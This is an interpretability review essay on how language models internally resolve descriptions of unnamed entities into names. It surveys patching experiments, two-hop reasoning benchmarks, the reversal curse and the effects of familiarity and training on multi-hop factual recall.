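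Arithmetic provides similar evidence. To solve "(4+17)*2+7=", the model has to compute 21 and then 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on what it replaced, so the later layers must have calculated with it.

Another control used a representation built without the J-lens. For each described entity, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states over prompts that implied the entity through different clues and asked different things about it. They subtracted the average for all the entities to get a vector for what was distinctive about that one. Then they split the vector into the part that 25 J-lens directions could reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. The table shows how often each swap put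 the new entity's answer first on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers exchanged | Success |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two entities | 60% |
| The part of the averaged vectors that J-lens directions reproduce | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged vectors | 28% |
| The rest, with the entity's J-lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The 61% is good evidence that different descriptions of one entity share something that the model uses, because the vector came from several descriptions at once. The table also supports the warning that the overall similarity of two states can mislead, because a small part of what distinguishes an entity's vector has most of the effect on the answer.

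Two-hop questions seem to depend heavily on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

### One entity, several questions

A swap that changes one answer might act on something narrower than the entity, such as a link between spiders and the number eight. If the model represents the entity itself, the same swap should also change the answers to other questions about it.

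Gurnee and colleagues tested this first on prompts that name the entity, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". Exchanging France for China gave Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. They used four questions for each of four categories, with these results:

- Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials.
- Swaps between months succeeded some of the time, and swaps between animals rarely.
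- Swaps between number words never succeeded in 48 trials.

Of 192 swaps, 76 worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures involved entities whose direction was weakly active before the swap. For number words, the model may compute with small numbers in some other way or represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens's. *J-Space* treats the overall figures as meaningful evidence that the model reuses one representation for several answers, but not that this representation fully controls them. That seems fair, though for countries the control is close to complete.

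The closest equivalent experiment for an unnamed entity used short Spanish passages that never mention the language. Swapping Spanish for French while the model read the question changed several answers. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The greeting changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, the answers to such questions changed to match the swap on essentially every trial.

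But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The J-lens showed "Spanish" about as often in these tasks as in the others, so the representation was present, but the model didn't rely on it. Changing the entity therefore changed the model's answers to questions about the entity, but not a more routine use of the same information.

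This exception may matter less for descriptions. Every word of a Spanish passage is evidence that the passage is in Spanish, so the model can keep using the words directly. No word in "the singer of 'Superstition'" directly indicates Stevie Wonder in that way.

Different uses of an entity can also depend on different layers. One test sentence mentions croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower, which together imply France. Removing the France direction from the earlier layers of the range where the J-lens works hardly affected how well the model named the country. But when the model was asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, the removal made it wrongly answer with the implied country about five times as often. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern across 63 such items. Testing only whether the model could name the country would have missed the role of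 those earlier layers.

### Names longer than one token

The entities described in the 50 questions all have single-token names, because the J-lens assigns directions only to single tokens. Most people's names are longer, so the J-lens has no direction for them. The direction for "tch", for example, does not stand for Tchaikovsky.

Gurnee and colleagues built a substitute by having Claude write passages that lead up to a name or word without containing it. They averaged the model's states at the end of these passages and corrected for what all such states share. The result is a vector for contexts where the name or word is due next.

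They then asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, and it answered "Russian". Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Neither swap worked with the directions for the first token of each name. Across 112 swaps, success with the new vectors depended little on the length of the name, while success with the J-lens fell sharply for longer names.

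This case is the closest to "the singer of 'Superstition'", because the text identifies an individual through his works and the question asks for a further fact about him. In early layers, however, the vectors sometimes pick up the final answer before they pick up the described entity, so some swaps might carry part of the new answer. The timing test ruled out this problem for the J-lens.

The explainer also lists several limits of the J-lens. Words with more than one meaning produce ambiguous readings, the average only approximates what the later layers do, and the lens can miss anything the model doesn't hold in a form close to words. Gurnee and colleagues add that the lens gives an unstructured list. If a text described two singers by their songs, both names might appear without showing which singer went with which song.

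The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, are largely favourable. Their reservations mostly concern the comparison that Gurnee and colleagues draw with conscious access in the human brain, which doesn't affect the entity swaps. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but Dehaene and Naccache point out that many of these may be facets of a single object, so 25 words in the lens's output don't necessarily represent 25 entities that the model has identified.

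### How far the swaps tested the plain name

Lindsey and colleagues took their California features from another description, "the state containing Oakland", so their swap shows that what the model computes from one description can replace what it computes from another. The researchers label features by the passages that activate them, so the Texas and California features presumably also respond to the states' names, but the swap doesn't test this.

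Gurnee and colleagues came closer by applying the same pair of J-lens directions, China and France, both to prompts that named France and to a prompt that only implied China. These directions aren't tied to any particular wording. The method worked in both settings, which is evidence that names and descriptions feed a common representation that later layers can use. We can't tell whether it works equally well in both, because the 70% for unnamed entities and the 40% for named ones come from different entities and questions.

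They also made vectors from prompts of the form "Tell me about X", which contain the name. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then report it, and they used these vectors to swap in a different item. The J-lens part of the vectors put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So part of a vector made from a name could replace an item that no text had named. But the model had chosen that item freely and only had to report it, so the test didn't involve a description or a further fact about the item.

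The model may also rely more on the shared representation when it has only a description. Gurnee and colleagues include one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without the J-lens directions, which would mean that the model can recall facts from a name in a way that it can't from a description. But their results are mixed. Swapping named countries changed the answers, and removing the directions badly hurt performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, perhaps partly because trivia questions often describe things without naming them.

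A direct test would insert the hidden state from "the capital of Texas is" at the matching point in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", then do the reverse, and repeat this with other US states and other questions, such as the governor or the largest city. The existing swaps show only that later layers can apply whichever relation the question requires to an entity the text never named. They don't show how much else the description's hidden state shares with the name's, or how often the model uses this route when nobody intervenes.

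### Correct answers without resolution

If a test looks only at answers, it matters how often the model takes the other routes. The model can link Dallas and Austin directly, or it can guess from the form of the question. For example, the United States is a reasonable guess for the host of almost any Olympic Games. Sometimes the anchor's name reveals the answer. The University of Washington is evidently in the United States, so the model could name its country's national anthem without knowing anything about the university.

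Yang, Kassner and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude these routes (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2024). In their main example, the description "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" stands for 1984, and the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics that year.

They built their questions from Wikidata and filtered them as follows:

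1. They discarded a question if GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku could guess the described country from the anchor's name alone.
2. They applied rules against likely coincidences. For instance, they dropped questions where an event took place in the country of the person's birth, which rules out the Scarlett Johansson example itself. About 100,000 questions remained.
3. They discarded a question if the anchor and the answer, under any of their names, appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections. This left about 32,000.
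4. Like Biran and colleagues, they set aside, for each model, the questions that it could still answer without the anchor.
5. They also set aside answers in which the model listed several candidates or wrote out the described entity first.

After the third step they also removed some of the questions about years, which left 7,232 in the dataset. The filtering would almost certainly have removed the Dallas question, because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin.

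Yang and colleagues then took the questions for which a model could answer both one-hop questions, one leading from the anchor to the described entity and the other from the entity's name to the answer. They counted how often the model also answered the two-hop question. This is nearly the comparison we want, because the model's score with the name is 100% by construction, so any shortfall comes from having only the description. The table gives the results for the two best of the 41 models they tested.

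| Described entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In these two, a description of a country worked almost as well as the country's name, but a description of a year hardly worked at all. The overall averages are not very informative, because nearly all the questions left after filtering concern years. The figures for countries rest on at most 166 questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

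The public collections can't include everything these models saw in training, so the filtering may have missed some questions. As a further check, the researchers removed country questions whose anchor and answer appeared together in a Google search. Success rates fell by an average of only about 3% in relative terms across the five models with enough questions left. On a similar dataset they built without any of the precautions, models scored about three times as high as on SOCRATES.

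When a model fails a question about a year, it may not have worked out the year, or it may have done so but been unable to use it. Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the smaller Mistral 7B and recovered the described entity more often for countries than for years, so at least part of the gap seems to arise during resolution. But the questions also ask for different kinds of facts. Those about countries mostly ask for a national anthem or a standard country code, while those about years mostly ask who won a particular prize, which requires the model to combine the year with the prize. Back-patching has also shown that a model can have a usable entity and still fail to retrieve a fact about it, so we shouldn't attribute the whole gap to a failure to identify the year.

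### Why writing the name helps

When Yang and colleagues let the models explain their steps before answering, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the difference in scores between countries and years became much smaller. The models evidently had the facts they needed and could combine them once they had written out the described entity.

The researchers' explanation is that writing "1984" turns the description into a name. The model can then process the name from the first layer on, whereas it may resolve a description too late or not at all.

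They offer this as a conjecture and support it with two observations. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work through the steps internally, with a hint to use the person's birth year, left its score at 6.1%. When it wrote out its steps and still failed, it had named the wrong entity for the description in 96% of those cases. But writing out steps also gives the model more tokens to compute with, and neither observation separates that benefit from the benefit of having the name.

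Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the most active J-lens directions did much less harm when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working on school mathematics problems than when it answered them directly. They think the written steps partly replace the internal representation.

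## How familiarity affects resolution

A description involves two entities and a fact that links them, and a model may have learned a lot or a little about each of the three. "Familiar" can therefore mean that the described entity is well known, that the anchor entity is well known, or that the model has learned the link well in the direction the description requires.

The anchor, the described entity and the connection between them often differ in familiarity. In "the mother of Tom Cruise", the anchor is a film star, the described entity (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) is known mainly as his mother, and texts that connect them probably start with him. "The son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" describes somebody famous through somebody obscure, and few texts state the connection starting with her. If the described entity's fame mattered most, the son would be easier to identify than the mother.

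### A famous son and an obscure mother

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent. They asked it for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they then asked it ten times to name a child of the parent, and counted a success if it named the celebrity at least once. Because the pairs included only parents GPT-4 had already named, its success rates on them were 100% for naming the parent and 33% for naming the child.

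GPT-4's training may have made it less likely to give information about private individuals. To check, Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-1 models without this training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

A model can therefore fail to resolve a description even when the described entity is famous. But the test can't show whether the anchor or the link causes the failure, because every parent on the list is less famous than the child and, presumably, mentioned second in texts. Berglund and colleagues also call the result tentative because they don't know what GPT-4's training text contained.

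Their main experiment controls for fame by using invented people. They fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first and another 30 with the description first, each fact in 30 wordings. Given a description, the largest model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the name-first case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training set. Fame can't explain the difference, because all the people and works were equally new to the model.

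Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation in which training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include B, but doesn't reward changing its representation of B to include A. This fits the account of resolution in which early layers add stored facts to the anchor and the relation then selects one of them. If training never attached a son to the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", there is no son to select.

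Extra training examples can help a model follow a relation in the direction it hasn't learned. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) randomly paired real-life names to form 100 married couples and, in a separate test, 100 pairs of parent and child. When the model was trained in only one direction, its accuracy in the other stayed at zero. Accuracy rose to nearly 50% when the training data also included examples that lead from a person back to the same person, such as "the wife of Alice's husband".

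### How later models do in reverse

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 later models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question names whichever entity comes first in the source text and asks for the other, while a reverse question does the opposite. Both kinds contain a description, so the test covers the same step as the question about Tom Cruise's mother.

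A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it on Wikipedia. For stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones without written reasoning. Twelve of the 13 models did better on direct questions than on reverse ones. When GPT-5 could reason first, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

This gap is much smaller than GPT-4's. But the two tests use different facts, and the celebrities' parents were an extreme case, chosen from a list where one person in every pair was famous. So the improvement may come partly from easier questions.

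The gap disappeared when the models chose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall one of them. But the list contains the missing name. If "Oasis" is an option, a model can recall facts about Oasis, find the Boardwalk among them and choose Oasis, using only the association from the band to the venue. The result shows that the fact is stored, but not that a model can get from "the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk" to Oasis without seeing the name.

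### Facts a model can state but not use

Even when a model has learned the link from a description to a name, it may retrieve the name only when the name comes next in the text. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 works whose author it could name. At the end of "[title] was written by", the author was among the logit lens's top ten tokens for 78% of the works. In "The person who wrote [title] died in", the author was in the top ten at the description for at most 0.1% of the works at any layer from 8 to 26.

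Part of this difference comes from the logit lens itself. It measures how ready the model is to write a name, and only the first sentence requires one.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers replaced the description's state at layer 8 with the state the model forms when it reads the author's name. Accuracy on 758 two-hop questions rose from 27% to 39%, so for at least some questions, the name's state contained something useful that the description's state lacked. Most answers were still wrong, so a poorly resolved description was not the only cause of error.

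The researchers trained a linear map to translate between the two kinds of state, but fitting it on half of the authors gave no improvement for the other half. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation so that the model could use them in longer questions raised accuracy on other facts of that relation only from 54% to 56%. So how well a model can use a link seems to vary from fact to fact, even within a single relation such as authorship.

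### Two newly taught facts, or only one

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans separate the link from the entities more cleanly. They trained models on facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. There were 693 such trios of two people and a city. For 450 of them, training also included the two-hop question with its answer. For the other 243, training included only the separate facts, and the researchers later tested the models on questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

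All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they didn't. Without written steps, the two open models assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

Here the model has learned the link well, and in the direction asked, but it knows nothing else about Russ or Hay. Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies in Llama 3 8B:

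1. They trained the first fact of each trio into layers 0–12 and the second into layers 12–24, so that the model could look them up in the right order. Accuracy stayed at chance. They also point out that if order were the only problem, storing facts in random layers would put about half of them in the right order anyway.
2. They added a training objective that pushed the state at the end of the description, in layer 10 of 32, towards the described entity. The model learned to do this for the descriptions it trained on. On new descriptions, the described entity remained almost unreadable at that point.

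The second remedy is more informative because it measures the hidden state as well as the answer. It suggests that the model was not resolving the new descriptions at all, at least not by layer 10 in a form these measures could detect.

The results changed when the described entity was real. In 17 smaller training sets, each with about 20 facts, Llama 3 8B learned links from invented people to real entities, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Balesni and colleagues then asked two-hop questions, which required facts about Scala, such as its creator or release year, without naming it. The model correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the new links and about 65% of questions that named the real entity. Without writing out intermediate steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, roughly a third of what its knowledge of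 the second facts would allow.

The successful cases had a familiar described entity and an anchor that the model had only just encountered, so the anchor doesn't need to be famous. These cases may have succeeded because the described entity was familiar, or because the model had now learned the second fact in its original training. To separate these explanations, one could teach the model a new fact about Scala and ask for it through an old description, such as "the language that Martin Odersky created". Balesni and colleagues did not test this order, although they summarise their finding as applying whenever one of the two facts is natural.

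Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas looking up Hay's birthplace requires Hay as an input. For Scala, the original training may already have connected these two forms, which would explain the difference, but the researchers call the success surprising and do not identify its cause.

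### People who appear only in single facts

Real entities occur in text more often than invented ones, and in more kinds of sentence. Scala, for example, has occurred in sentences where a description refers to it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled this exposure by training small models from scratch on data about 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, a birth city, a university, a degree subject, an employer, a place of work, one friend and one enemy.

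The training text contained each person's biography in five wordings. For people in the exposed group, it could also contain statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. People in the held-out group appeared only in the biographies. Their friends and enemies were also in that group, so no combined statement involved any of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group, and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

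The table shows accuracy for a model with the Llama architecture. The last two columns compare accuracy on single facts from the held-out group with accuracy on questions that combine two of those facts.

| Extra training text about the exposed group | Two-hop, exposed | Single facts, held-out | Two-hop, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Single facts in a database format | 0% | 97% | 0% |
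| Combined facts in prose, naming the person in the middle | 2% | 92% | 2% |
| Combined facts in prose, not naming that person | 69% | 91% | 2% |
| Combined facts in a database format, not naming that person | 77% | 99% | 1% |

In the last row, the model answered 99% of single-fact questions about held-out people and 1% of questions that combined two facts. This isn't a case of missing knowledge. (In some of the GPT-2 runs, accuracy on the held-out group's single facts fell below 50%, so the failures there are harder to interpret.)

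Extra text helped when it referred to the person in the middle without naming them, as the two-hop questions do. The exposed group also had more text overall, but frequency alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the exposed people in the second and third rows also received extra text and it didn't help.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to individual people rather than a general way of combining facts. Consistent with this, the models failed questions that needed three facts even for the exposed group. But the study measured only final answers, so a model that failed may have identified the held-out friend without retrieving the birthday, or may never have identified the friend at all. The anchor and the described entity also always came from the same group, so we can't tell which of them needed the exposure. Testing the models on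 an exposed person's held-out friend would help distinguish the two.

These models were small, with at most 774 million parameters, and the researchers leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary text could have the same effect. If their result also holds for larger models and ordinary text, a well-known entity may be easier to resolve mainly because descriptions have referred to it so often. The number of times its name occurs would then be only a rough guide to how easily a model resolves it.

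### What popularity studies show

*ShadowBench* (2026) comes closest to sorting descriptions by the popularity of the described entity. It tests whether models can connect clues to a name they leave out. Models did better with popular entities than with obscure ones, and the most capable models did so in every category. Models with about 8 billion parameters showed this pattern less consistently, for instance on sport. Models that reasoned in writing did better than those that answered directly, often because they wrote down the missing name first.

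We'd expect this pattern if the popularity of the described entity helps, but also if popularity made no difference in itself, because clues about a popular person tend to be better known too. More texts mention that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" than mention who sang an obscure song, so a description of a popular entity usually has a well-known anchor and a link that the model has learned well.

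Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without written reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. The difference in storage was far larger in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. So when a small model fails with an obscure entity, it may lack the fact, while a large model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it.

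A fact counted as recalled only if the model answered both the direct and reverse questions correctly. A popular page's subject might be the anchor in one question and the described entity in the other, so these figures mix the two roles. They measure how well known the source page is, not the answer. Written reasoning raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones, so it helps even when a question needs only one fact.

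Popularity also affects how much a model recalls from a name. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they could about named entities, and measured each entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's answers covered 34% of the reference facts for the least popular entities and 47% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2's covered 35% and 47%, but Llama 4 Scout's covered about 9% at every level of popularity.

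The study contains no descriptions, but its results matter for comparing descriptions with names. If GPT-5.4 knows little about an entity even when the text names it, a poor answer from a description tells us little about resolution. The fair comparison uses only questions that the model can answer when it has the name. (Morand and colleagues' finding that frequency mattered more than length was also about names.)

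### Other reasons why famous entities might do better

Famous entities differ from obscure ones in ways that could raise scores without making descriptions easier to resolve. For example, their names may be shorter or more often a single token. But Balesni and colleagues chose single-token names for their invented people, and the models still failed, so a short name is not enough. Name length is more likely to distort the measurement, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a long name when the test requires the full name.

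A model is also more likely to guess a famous name. Changing the anchor and checking whether the answer stays the same can reveal guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* includes this check for a set of two-hop questions on which the model scored 75%. When the researchers replaced the anchor with one that leads to a different described entity, the model still gave the original answer to 7.9% of the questions. Excluding those questions lowered its original score by only one point. Guessing therefore explains little of the success on that set, though it could explain more where a few answers dominate. It can't explain GPT-4's trouble with the celebrities' parents, because Tom Cruise is a much more likely guess than his mother.

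The anchor may also lead straight to the final answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that when models correctly answered multi-hop questions from two collections about real entities, their internal states reflected a direct dependence of the answer on the anchor. Texts about famous people often give many facts together, which would strengthen such connections.

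When Balesni and colleagues put both facts about an invented trio in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions without written steps. It could not do this when the facts were in separate documents. They suggest that the shared document made the anchor directly predictive of the answer. However, such co-occurrence can't explain their result with Scala, because no text had mentioned Nadia Hassan-Virtanen together with Scala's creator.

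Finally, some familiar entities belong to small sets. There are only about 200 countries, so a model can do fairly well by choosing a plausible one. Years also form a small set, and many are very common in text, but Yang and colleagues' models did far worse on descriptions of years than on descriptions of countries. Being a common string from a short list is evidently not enough to make an entity easy to identify, although the year questions also asked for harder facts.

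For Scala and the other real entities, Balesni and colleagues compared how well the model predicted the correct answers with how well it predicted answers shuffled between questions. A model that had learned only the range of likely answers would have done equally well on both, but theirs did clearly better on the correct ones. Results still varied greatly with the type of entity described, so an average over types can hide large differences.

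### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tells known names from unknown ones

Chat models' scores also depend on familiarity because the models can decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model's output was an apology and a statement that it had no definite record of such a sports figure.

In the attribution graph, a group of "can't answer" features pushes the model towards declining to answer. Features that respond to any conversation with a user activate this group, so it appears to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

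When the model recognises Michael Jordan's name, features specific to him activate others that represent known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, which would otherwise hinder a reply, and the model answers "Basketball".

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers switched on the known-entity and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, once chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply. But these effects needed very strong interventions, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

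A model can also answer wrongly when it knows the name but not the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, one model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

All of these questions name the person, so they don't show whether the circuit responds to a description. The nearest evidence comes from a medical example in the same paper. The text described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms of preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, without using the word. Features for preeclampsia still became active, including some that respond most strongly to the word. With the preeclampsia features suppressed, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead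 of visual disturbances.

A description can therefore activate features for a familiar condition. If a description of Michael Jordan likewise activated his features, it might also suppress the "can't answer" group of features. Nobody has shown this for a person in this model, and finding active preeclampsia features doesn't show that the known-entity features were active too.

The anchor's name might affect the circuit instead. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could activate the unfamiliar-name features and make the model decline to name her son, even if it had partly identified him. "Tom Cruise" could suppress the "can't answer" group even when the model hasn't learned his mother's name, much as happened with Karpathy. Whether the model tries to answer would then depend on how famous the anchor is, not on whether the model had resolved the description.

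Refusals could explain part of GPT-4's low score on the celebrities' parents, particularly since the prompt allowed it to say that it didn't know, but not all of it, because the Llama-1 models without chat training had the same weakness. Newer models may also give less information about people. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, GPT-5.4 returned no facts for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 of the 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training is responsible. Tests that rely on chat models' answers may therefore underestimate how often the models identify people.

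### How to isolate the described entity

None of these studies varies the familiarity of the described entity while keeping the anchor and the link constant. The experiment with Scala could be adapted to do so. Researchers would invent several hundred people, randomly assign each a favourite novelist, and teach a model these links, using the same wordings and number of repetitions for each. The anchors and links would then be equally hard on average, and only the novelists' familiarity would differ.

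If the researchers used an open model with public training text, they could count how often each novelist appears in that text. They could separately count how often a description refers to the novelist, since Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that this may matter more. They would also need popular and obscure novelists with names of similar length.

Two measures are more useful than asking for the favourite novelist's name, which the model would almost always give correctly after training. (It did so more than 99% of the time with the links to real entities.) The first is whether the hidden state at the end of "Nadia's favourite novelist" is closer to the state for the right name than to the states for other equally well-known novelists. The second is how often the model correctly answers a further question, such as where the novelist was born, counting only questions it answers correctly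 when given the name.

If the model still did better with popular novelists on both measures, the familiarity of the described entity would itself matter. If it did better only on the second, it might be resolving the descriptions equally well but using the result more easily when the novelist is popular. If the difference disappeared on both, the advantage of famous entities in ordinary questions would probably come from the better-known anchors and links that usually accompany them.

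## How training produces the ability to resolve descriptions

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next word in each text. This doesn't require a description and a name to produce the same hidden state. Suppose one training text contains "Stevie Wonder's mother, Lula" and another contains "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". The model can learn from these to predict his mother's name after "Stevie Wonder's mother" and his name after "the singer of 'Superstition'". If it never has to predict anything about his mother after "the singer of 'Superstition'", it can learn both facts perfectly and still be unable to combine them.

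### What the next word requires

For a text with tokens x(1) to x(n), training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(x(t+1) | x(1), …, x(t)).

The state at the end of a description affects this sum by helping to predict the next token and, through attention, later ones. The next token is often a word like "was" or "and", which would fit any singer. Most of the pressure to identify Stevie Wonder therefore comes from later words that depend on him, such as "Michigan" in "the singer of 'Superstition' was born in Michigan".

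Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, studied this with an artificial language. Its two-hop sentences, which have the form "a's mother's birthplace is c", combine two relations without naming the mother. They generated two groups of 500 entities with no facts in common. Their models learned single facts about both groups but saw two-hop sentences about only one. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other group.

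One of their models runs its layers twice. Between the two passes, it takes the word it would predict just after the description and makes that word's input vector available to the second pass. If it predicts the mother's name, the second pass can continue as though the text had named her. The model answered almost every test question when trained only on the final answers, but almost none when trained on every word, because the correct prediction after the description was then the next relation ("birthplace") instead of the mother's name. Leaving that prediction out of training raised the model's peak accuracy to 93%, but accuracy fell to 6% as training continued. The conflict is less extreme in ordinary text, where a name sometimes does follow a description.

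Another version has a separate internal stream that finds the mother and doesn't have to predict the next word. After training on answers alone, it got 99% of the questions right. Zhang and Chen then trained a variant that passed on the stream's hidden state without converting it into the name's input vector. This variant still identified the right entity for at least 99.9% of the questions, but its accuracy was only 2% because the next lookup couldn't use the result.

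Something similar happens when researchers add facts to large pretrained models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* used fine-tuning to teach models altered facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a real person, and then asked for that country's head of state. The models could state the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers measured how far the description's state was from the state for the new entity's name:

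distance = |h(description) − h(name)|² / |h(name)|².

Fine-tuning taught the model to write "Japan", but it did not move the model's state for "her country of citizenship" closer to its state for "Japan". At layer 24 of 28, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after.

When the researchers added this distance to the training loss, the distance fell to 0.16 and accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to 71%. They also tried pulling the description's state towards the vector that makes the model write the name, but accuracy was then at most 23%. Evidently, the model cannot always look up another fact from a state that leads it to write a name. However, fine-tuning repeats a single fact many times, while the original training presents an entity in far more contexts, which may bring the two states closer together.

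### How a small model learns to combine facts

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a study from August 2026, tracks how this ability develops in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The study uses an artificial world with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts. The researchers set aside 5% of the facts and built two-hop examples only from the rest. They trained the model on all the single facts and on 273,600 two-hop examples, each with an anchor, two relations and an answer, as in "Superstition, singer, mother, Lula". The test questions combined facts in ways the model had not seen.

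| Fact that resolves the description | Fact that answers the question | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop examples | Used in two-hop examples | 100% |
| Set aside | Used in two-hop examples | Over 80% |
| Used in two-hop examples | Set aside | Almost 0% |
| Set aside | Set aside | Almost 0% |

The model began by memorising. At an early checkpoint, the logit lens already showed the answer to a training question, although the model had not yet formed a clear representation of the described entity. Accuracy on the combinations in the table's top row rose only after much more training, and accuracy on those in the row below rose even later.

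The researchers also used the logit lens to locate the described entity in the finished model. In our example, Stevie Wonder was highly probable at the token "singer" by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of "mother" fell and that of "Lula" rose at the token "mother", as if the model had begun looking up the answer. The researchers therefore took the state at "singer" after layer 5 as the model's representation of the described entity.

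They then tested whether this representation stays the same when a different fact leads to the same entity. In a two-hop question, they replaced the state for "Superstition, singer" with the state from another single fact about him, such as "Sir Duke, singer", and checked whether the model still answered "Lula". Early in training it usually didn't, so its representation of an entity depended on the description that produced it. The swap began to work for facts from the two-hop examples at about the time the model mastered new combinations of those facts, and later for the facts that had been set aside, when accuracy in the second row of the table rose. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring it.

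This is good evidence that different descriptions of one entity come to produce interchangeable states. It doesn't show that these states match the one the name produces, because every replacement state came from another description. The description's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the name's state after layer 1, where the model starts to process a name. There is no particular reason to expect an ordinary network to use the same format in layers so far apart, but the mismatch matters if a fact is stored only in the layers that process the name.

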